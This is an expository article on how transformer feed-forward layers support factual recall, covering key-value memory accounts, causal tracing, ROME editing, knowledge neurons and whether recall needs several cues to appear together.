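# How factual recall in transformer feed-forward layers depends on cues that appear together

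## How a transformer completes a factual sentence

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to supply a fact that its input does not contain. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model continues with "basketball". The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the fact has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside trained networks, trace much of this recall to the feed-forward layers, which are repeated throughout the model. They describe these layers as a memory in which an input pattern (a key) retrieves some content (a value). It is less clear whether one cue is enough to retrieve a fact or whether several have to appear together.

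The research is about the transformer, the architecture behind today's main language models. The six words about Michael Jordan are enough to illustrate its parts.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into units of text called tokens. A token can be a whole word or a fragment, and the split differs between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). In the running example, each word can count as one token, which gives six positions, with "Michael" at position 1, "Jordan" at position 2 and "of" at position 6.

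An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, an older model that appears in many of the experiments). A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, but later layers can read from it whatever earlier layers wrote there. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

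$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP. (Each of them first rescales its input, a step that the formulas here leave out.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds to position $i$ a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the positions up to $i$:

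$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one and depend on how well the vector at $i$ matches the vector at $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. A head at "Jordan" can put most of its weight on "Michael" and so copy the first name to the surname's position. Attention also uses "keys" and "values" to compute these weights and copies, but they are unrelated to the keys and values of the feed-forward memory.

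A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{out}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{in}\,(x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\right)$$

The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This step matters for joint cues because without it the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer's response to a sum of two inputs would always equal the sum of its responses to each.

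After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "of" with each column of the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "basketball" gets the highest probability.

### What can meet where

Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "Jordan" are therefore identical whether the sentence continues with "plays the sport of" or "was born in". Feed-forward layers at that position can combine "Michael" with "Jordan", but they cannot combine the player with the request for a sport, because the request comes later. Only the positions from "plays" onwards can do that. In "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", the request comes before the name, so it is available at "Jordan".

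A feed-forward layer's depth also limits which cues it can use, because attention must already have brought them to its position. In some models, including GPT-J and the Pythia family, attention and feed-forward layers at the same depth run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer can use information from only one token.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. A cue is any part of the input that helps select the fact. It can be a name token, the whole subject, the relation, or a constraint on the answer.

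Two positions come up constantly: the final position, "of", where the model makes its prediction, and the last subject token, "Jordan", where much of the information about the subject gathers. It gathers there because information flows only forward. As Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the last subject position is the only one in the subject that can attend to all the others. At "Michael", one position earlier, the subject could still be Michael Phelps.

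Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, combines these parts in an idealised account of almost the same sentence. An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there map the combination to one person and add facts about him, such as his sport and team. Another head carries these facts to the last position, where they raise the score of "basketball". Real models are less tidy than this account. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar reliance on early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. Whether feed-forward layers do most of the recall therefore depends somewhat on the model.

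### Superposition

Researchers describe a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in the vector space. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. They mostly do not find a separate neuron for each feature, such as one for Michael Jordan and another for basketball. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions or neurons, with slight overlaps between the features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that superposition appeared in small artificial models when features were rare in the training data, and that there is evidence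 of it in the early layers of a real language model. Rarity helps because features that seldom occur together, such as Michael Jordan and a little-known Bulgarian chemist, seldom interfere with each other.

A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues calculate, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. This complicates the study of cues, because a single neuron responds to many unrelated inputs and recognition of a single name may be spread over many neurons. A search for one neuron that fires for "Michael" and "Jordan" together can therefore fail even if the layer as a whole responds to the pair.

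### Tools for looking inside

*PatchLens* divides the methods into observational ones, which read the model's internal state to show what it represents, and interventional ones, which change that state to show what the model uses. Most disputes about factual recall involve both kinds of evidence.

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, then measures how much worse the answer gets. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on 1,500 athletes whose sport the model identified correctly. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages barely harmed the lookup of the sport, which suggests that the model has already combined the name tokens by then. A large loss shows that the model relied on the component, but a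 small loss is weaker evidence because other components sometimes compensate, which the literature calls self-repair. Replacing outputs with zeros can also push the network into states that never occur in normal use.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can save the vector at "Ruth" while the model processes "Babe Ruth plays the sport of" and insert it at "Jordan" in the running example. If the answer changes to "baseball", the vector carried information that determines the answer. That information could be the sport itself or just the player's identity, which later layers convert into a sport.

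Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

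Such numbers depend on the intervention, so a single experiment can easily mislead readers about which layers matter. In Qwen-based models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but cutting the same layers out of the restored computation changed little. They attribute the small change to the cutting method. A further test, in which they set whole outputs to zero, agreed with the restoration result.

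In attention knockout, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. The method shows that necessary information moves between particular positions at a certain depth, but not what that information is. The window covers several layers because information can bypass the block if it moved to another position in an earlier layer.

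A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off an internal vector. Google DeepMind's team built one from the model's own weights to tell baseball, basketball and American football apart, and by layer 6 its accuracy at the last token of the name was about 90 per cent. This shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it, because a probe measures correlation. To test whether the model uses it, the team patched along the direction found by a version of the probe trained on examples.

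The logit lens skips the remaining layers, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In layer 22 of GPT-J, the list for the last token of "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The results are only approximate in early layers, and in some models the lens gives no plausible tokens. *MicroLens* (2026) describes successors such as the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. A list with no relevant tokens is poor evidence that a fact is absent, since the vector may hold the fact in a form that doesn't yet resemble an output token.

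Direct logit attribution goes down to single components. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers wrote, so each component's contribution to the logit of "basketball" is just the product

$$c \cdot u_{\text{basketball}}$$

where $c$ is what the component wrote at the final position and $u$ is the unembedding vector of the token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, refined the method to divide a head's contribution between the subject tokens and the relation tokens that it read from. Direct attribution misses whatever a component achieves by way of later layers. There is also a trap in it for anyone interested in joint cues. The contributions always add up, because the architecture adds them, and this would hold even if every one of them depended on subject and relation together. A tidy sum over components does not by itself show that the cues acted separately.

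More recent work tries to map whole computations. *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward layers for more interpretable components, then graphs how these components influence one another on a given prompt. The graph is accurate about the original model only to the extent that the replacement model matches it.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether recall needs several cues together can mean at least four things. In each case, the correct completion depends on more than one cue, but the cases may differ in whether some component must respond to the cues jointly or separate responses can add up to the answer.

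The cues that appear together can be the tokens of one name. "Michael" also begins the name of Michael Phelps, a swimmer, and "Jordan" also ends the name of Barbara Jordan, a politician, so neither token alone identifies the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model can first combine the two tokens at the position of "Jordan".

A factual sentence can contain a subject and a relation. "Michael Jordan" is associated with a birthplace, a team and a shoe brand as well as a sport, while "plays the sport of" applies to thousands of athletes. In the running example, the model can use these cues together only after the name is complete. It might not need to use them together if one part of the model raises the scores of all tokens connected with Jordan, another raises the scores of all sports, and "basketball" gains from both.

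Completing a sentence can also require a chain of two facts. To complete "The sport that Michael Jordan plays was invented by" with "James Naismith", the model needs basketball as the cue for a second lookup, but the word isn't in the text. A layer has to produce this cue early enough for later layers to use it.

A prompt can also set several constraints on one answer, as in "The basketball player who spent the 1994 season in minor-league baseball is". Each description fits many people, and the model has to produce the name of someone who fits both.

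## Feed-forward layers as a key-value memory

The idea that feed-forward layers are a memory comes mainly from two papers, which define "key" and "value" differently. In one definition, each neuron is a separate memory with its own key and value. In the other, the key is the activity of all the layer's neurons at once, and every fact shares the same matrix. Researchers studying joint cues should look for neurons that respond to two cues together if each neuron is a memory. If facts share a matrix, there may be no such neuron, and researchers should look at the pattern across the whole layer.

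### One memory per neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer as

$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, written as a row, and $f$ is the non-linearity. This is the earlier feed-forward formula with new names: $K$ is $W_{in}$, and $V$ is the transpose of $W_{out}$. As a sum over neurons, it becomes

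$$FF(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ (row $i$ of $K$) and a value $v_i$ (row $i$ of $V$). The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. If the product is positive, the layer multiplies $v_i$ by it and adds the result to the residual stream. Older "neural memory" designs worked almost the same way, but a softmax forced their coefficients to sum to one. A standard feed-forward layer doesn't have this constraint, so hundreds of memories can be strongly active at once.

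To find out what the keys respond to, the team studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536 keys. The team sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all, and computed each key's coefficient at every token of every sentence in the training data. For each key, they kept the 25 passages with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

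Every key had at least one identified pattern, and the average was 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they were more often about meaning. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

The top passages for one key in layer 6 are about the military and end in "base" or "bases", so the key seems to detect the two cues together. We can't tell from top passages alone whether it needs both, because military passages with other endings might also activate it, but less strongly. For a key in layer 5, either the word or the topic seems to be enough. Most of its top passages end in "press", but some are about journalism and others about pushing a button, and one ends in "news".

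The annotators also saw only the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly, a tiny sample of the inputs that activate it. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's memories, so the average neuron must be active on roughly a tenth of inputs or more. In a training set of over 100 million tokens, that is roughly ten million positions or more.

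A further experiment came closer to testing which parts of a passage activate a key. The team took 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, and the 50 passages that activated each one most. They removed the first, last or a random token from each passage and measured how much the key's coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, although removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

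Removing a token shows whether a key depends on it, but not whether the key depends on several tokens jointly. If the coefficient falls when "bases" is removed, the key might have responded to the combination of topic and word, or it might have added up separate contributions from each. Telling these apart would also have required measuring the coefficient with each cue alone and with neither. When the last token is removed, the coefficient comes from the position of a different word, whose vector started from a different embedding, so some change is almost inevitable.

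### What the values contribute

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to get a ranking of tokens, much as the logit lens does with intermediate vectors. They then checked whether the top token matched the word following the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

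Some values rank the word that tends to follow their pattern highest, but most do not. One of the clearest cases is a neuron in layer 15 whose value ranks "part" highest. Of the 50 passages that activate it most strongly, 92 per cent continue with that word, as in "in large part". This is a memory for a phrase, and the experiment does not show a neuron that stores a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport. Later work extended the idea from textual patterns to facts.

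The team also examined how memories combine, using 4,000 passages from outside the training data. In every layer, the output's top token matched no single memory's top token in at least about 68 per cent of cases. When there was a match, the word to be predicted was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of".

The 68 per cent does not show that the layer responds to combinations of cues, because simply adding the memories' scores can produce the same result. Suppose two memories are active, each responding to a single cue. One gives "Chicago" a score of 3 and "basketball" a score of 2, while the other gives "football" 3 and "basketball" 2. "Basketball" has the highest total, 4, although neither memory ranks it first.

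The same kind of compromise appeared between layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the model's leading candidate, the new candidate was usually the top token in neither the layer's output nor the residual stream, and only rarely the layer's own top token.

### One memory per pattern of activity

Meng and colleagues reached their definition through causal tracing. In the experiment on GPT-2 XL described earlier, they restored outputs at the last subject token across ten neighbouring layers at a time, and restoring feed-forward outputs helped far more than restoring attention outputs. Restoring either output in a single layer had a negligible effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers.

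A variant of the experiment gives stronger evidence for the role of the feed-forward layers. The team restored the whole vector at the last subject token, but held later feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it at higher layers still did. So the answer must depend on what the feed-forward layers in between do to the subject's vector. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no comparable difference.

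Not every fact followed this pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important lookup took place at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" contributed little. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model relied mainly on "Madame".

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and put out its properties, which attention later copies to the final position. To describe how a layer could do this, they treated $W_{out}$ as a linear associative memory, a kind of model that dates from the 1970s. The key is now the vector of all the layer's activations,

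$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

and the value is whatever the output matrix produces from it, $v = W_{out}\,k$. The key is therefore not a row of weights. It is a pattern of activity that the input causes, with one number for each neuron. Many facts can share the same neurons as long as their patterns differ.

Because $W_{out}$ is linear, a key that is the sum of two other keys retrieves exactly the sum of their values. If a layer's output for two cues together is to differ from the sum of its outputs for each cue alone, $W_{in}$ and the non-linearity have to create the difference before the lookup in $W_{out}$.

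### How to write one fact into the matrix

If $W_{out}$ works as an associative memory, it should be possible to insert a new fact by calculation. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea, using a standard least-squares argument to calculate the edit.

Write $W$ for $W_{out}$. Put the keys that the matrix already handles side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. (These are now lists of activations and outputs, unlike the weight matrices in the per-neuron formula.) Assume that training has found the $W$ that minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Then

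$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The editor wants a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$ and otherwise keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

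$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtract the equation for the old matrix, and write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, which records how strongly the neurons are active and which ones are active together. The result is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The change has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. The column is proportional to the error being corrected. The row determines which neurons contribute to the correction, and the factor $C^{-1}$ shifts the correction away from neurons heavily used for other facts.

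A layer with two neurons and two outputs is enough to see this at work. Let the outputs be scores for basketball and baseball. The memory holds a basketball player with key $(2, 0)$ and value $(2, 0)$, and a baseball player with key $(0, 1)$ and value $(0, 2)$. This gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that Michael Jordan's key is $(2, 1)$, the sum of the two stored keys. The memory returns $(2, 2)$, a tie between the sports. To turn him into a baseball player, the editor asks for $(0, 4)$, so the error to correct is $(-2, 2)$. The row is $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$, its product with $k_*$ is 2, and $\Lambda$ is therefore $(-1, 1)$. The new matrix is

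$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & -1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

It returns $(0, 4)$ for Jordan, as required, but the basketball player now gets $(1, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, and the baseball player gets $(-1, 3)$ instead of $(0, 2)$. This damage is unavoidable because Jordan's key is the sum of the other two, which means the changes to their values must add up to the change in his. Least squares divides that change equally between them.

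A neuron that responds to the combination solves most of the problem. Add a third neuron that is active at strength 1 for Jordan and otherwise hardly ever, so that its entry in $C$ is only 0.1 and its column in $W$ starts at zero. Jordan's key is now $(2, 1, 1)$. The same formula puts most of the correction on the new neuron, and each score of the two other players changes by only a sixth of a point instead of a whole one. The neuron does not have to be a dedicated "Michael Jordan neuron". Any activity that the other keys lack would help in the same way. (How many such keys fit into one layer is a separate question of storage limits.)

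In a real model, ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. To compute $k_*$, it averages the activations at the last subject token over texts made of a short random opening followed by the subject's name. It then searches for a $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Michael Jordan is a". The key contains the subject but not the relation, so the same value has to work for any question that follows the name.

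In tests, ROME inserted 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After almost every edit, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one, and it also did so for 96.4 per cent of the paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept their original object, the model gave the correct object the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit.

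### Does editing show where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. On average, edits generalised best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this agreement fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. At a range of layers, they measured the tracing effect for each fact and how well ROME could overwrite it. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and if editors should change a fact where it is stored, the two measures should correlate.

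The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so scores varied little between facts and tracing had little to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and there the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5 per cent on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task imitated the tracing experiment by adding noise to the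 subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They argue that causal tracing measures where the model's internal vectors carry information about a fact, not where changing the weights will alter the answer. They do not dismiss the method, since it helped reveal the importance of the last subject token.

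ROME's success therefore shows only that a feed-forward layer can serve as an associative memory when someone writes a strong enough association into it. The model may have originally stored the fact in a different layer or in a different form.

### The search for knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to locate facts much more precisely. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they looked for individual neurons that express a given fact in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They examined the neurons at the position of the blank, where attention can bring information about both the subject and the relation. A neuron there that is specific to one fact would therefore be a strong candidate for one that detects the two cues together.

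Their method raises a neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}_i$ and adds up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

A neuron that scores high on many prompts for the same fact counts as a knowledge neuron. The method typically selects two to five per fact. Dai and colleagues found that setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer but had little effect on most other tokens.

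Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar instead of facts, using the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun, and setting it to zero made plural words less likely in general. Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with a plural. So the neuron seems to follow which words occur together in text more than the rule of grammar.

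The effects were also small. Setting the neurons to zero reversed the model's choice between the singular and plural forms in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Meng and colleagues also found that such edits had little effect in GPT-2 XL, which preferred the new object in 28.7 per cent of cases after editing, compared with 22.2 per cent before.

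*Darkness Visible* (2026) is more critical still. It repeats the method on 20 prompts, in one layer with 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of them were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that these neurons push the output towards function words such as "the" and away from the fact.

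This is a small test, and the score measures each neuron separately, so it may not predict the effect of zeroing 20 neurons together. But the overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores a particular fact. A neuron can strongly influence an answer without containing anything specific to that answer.

The paper also concludes that the facts arrive through attention. The experiment examined only one layer, so feed-forward layers could still act as a memory. In Meng and colleagues' account, feed-forward layers would retrieve the facts at the subject's position before attention delivered them.

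Niu and colleagues also criticize ROME. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL produced "lawyer" for a toothache but still produced "dentist" for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model's output did not consistently reflect the change when the sentence began with the city. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which should not be called knowledge.

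Whether these stored associations count as knowledge depends on what one expects of knowledge, but the key-value account still describes the lookup quite well in these examples. A memory that responds to the key for "toothache" should respond to "tooth pain" only if the earlier layers give both phrases similar keys. Likewise, changing the value for "Canada" should not change what the model retrieves for "Ottawa". Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. The failures show that the memory depends heavily on its cues, and that editing one entry does not update the facts that logically follow from it.

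### Are single neurons the right unit?

Single neurons may not be the natural unit of memory, because under superposition one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature has a single meaning.

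*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoder features in five models, using a standard set of tests. In one test, a language model describes what activates a feature, then uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78 and ordinary neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each position raised the neurons' score to 0.77. The autoencoders' advantage was just as small on several other tests, and on some of them the neurons did better.

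This is encouraging for the per-neuron view, but only in comparison. The same test gave a score of 0.68 for an untrained model with random weights, so a score of 0.71 is weak evidence of what a neuron stores. A manual check gives clearer evidence. One annotator looked at the ten texts that most activated each feature, without knowing where the feature came from, and found no clear pattern for 36 of 50 neurons and 35 of 50 autoencoder features.

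Geva and colleagues had found a pattern for every key they sampled. Differences between the models may partly explain the different results, but the standards also differed. Their annotators only needed a pattern that recurred in three of 25 passages, and could list several patterns for one key. A neuron that responds to a mixture of things can meet that standard and still seem uninterpretable to someone looking for a single theme.

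Other features might divide the layer up better than neurons do. Ye and colleagues also compared Gemma's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer that learns to predict the layer's output from its input. By their measure, 66 per cent of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the neurons. The transcoder may have separated features that are mixed together in the neurons, or it may have learned features that the layer does not use. The study does not establish which, so researchers need to confirm in the original model any joint-cue feature they find in a transcoder.

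Ye and colleagues also apply the key-value formula to the gated layers of recent models such as Llama. In these layers, a neuron's coefficient is the product of two numbers, each from a separate comparison with the input. A single neuron can therefore directly combine two cues by multiplication, though it may not do so.

### More than one route to a fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a set of layers instead of a single location. They wanted a set that processes a subject well enough for the model to answer a question about it, but that no longer does so if any layer is removed. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

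For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" without losing the answer "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier evidence that models process subjects early.

They then try to skip layers. Each skipped layer receives vectors from a run on another name, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", Merkel's vector did not have to pass through that layer. The procedure jumps as far ahead as it can at every step, until the remaining path has no layer it can skip.

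Almost every fact needed more than one layer. Counting the embedding as a step, the average path had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. Paths skipped at least one layer in 33 per cent of LLaMA's cases and 79 per cent of Qwen's. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different path for about four facts in five. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the model, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

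This kind of redundancy could explain why tracing and editing disagree. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a necessary step in processing the subject, even if the fact is not stored there. The alternative paths also fit Hase and colleagues' idea that several layers could supply the same fact.

The experiment is limited as evidence about feed-forward memory because it treats each whole layer, including attention, as one unit. Some of the early steps may put the name together rather than retrieve anything about the person. It's also unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it, since they may just be leftovers from training.

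### What survives

The key-value formula holds for any layer of this shape, even one with random weights, so later criticism does not affect it. The empirical claim is that trained models use their feed-forward layers to look things up. For subjects, the best evidence is still the experiment in which Meng and colleagues held these layers at their noisy values. It shows that the layers' output matters without relying on edits or on the meaning of single neurons. None of the later criticism overturns this result, although the experiment covers only GPT-style models and reports an average over facts.

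The shared-matrix definition fits the evidence better than simpler versions, as long as the lookup can extend over several layers. There is little evidence that a few neurons contain a fact, and the work on LLaMA and Qwen makes it look unlikely that a single layer does.

That extension makes joint cues harder to study. Later layers compute their keys from an input that includes what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so two cues could combine gradually, with each layer separating "Michael Jordan" a little further from the other Michaels and Jordans. A researcher who tests those layers one at a time could find only weak responses to the combination, even if the model needs both names to identify the player.

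## What it means for recall to need two cues at once

A single neuron can respond to a full name but to neither half of it. Suppose that the vector at the surname's position contains two features. The feature $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. A neuron that gives each feature a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1 computes

$$\text{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$$

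where ReLU is the non-linearity that sets negative numbers to zero. There are four cases:

| Name | $m$ | $j$ | $m + j - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team treats a neuron that acts as an AND gate as the simplest way for a feed-forward layer to recognise an athlete from two name tokens. If its value vector points towards "basketball", the neuron retrieves the sport for Michael Jordan and nothing for Michael Smith.

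A trained network's bias need not be exactly −1. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - b)$, where training sets the threshold $b$. With $b = 0.5$, the neuron outputs 0.5 for one name and 1.5 for both. It responds a little to Michael Smith, but its response to both names is larger than the sum of its responses to each name alone, so the lookup is still conjunctive. With $b = 0$, the outputs are 1 and 2, and the neuron just adds. Depending on the threshold, the neuron can therefore compute a strict AND, plain addition, or something in between.

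### The non-linear excess

Google DeepMind's team measures how far a unit is from plain addition with the non-linear excess. If $f$ is the unit's output, the excess is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{Michael only}) - f(\text{Jordan only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

In a real model, each term except the first is an average over many names, such as all the Michaels with other surnames.

The last term corrects for the unit's resting level, which in real neurons is often far from zero. If a unit outputs 5 with neither name, 6 with either one and 7 with both, then each name adds 1 and the cues do not interact. Without the last term, the formula would give 7 − 6 − 6 = −5, because it subtracts the resting level twice and includes it only once. Adding the 5 back gives zero.

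| Unit | Neither | Michael only | Jordan only | Both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Linear, $m + j$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(m + j - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
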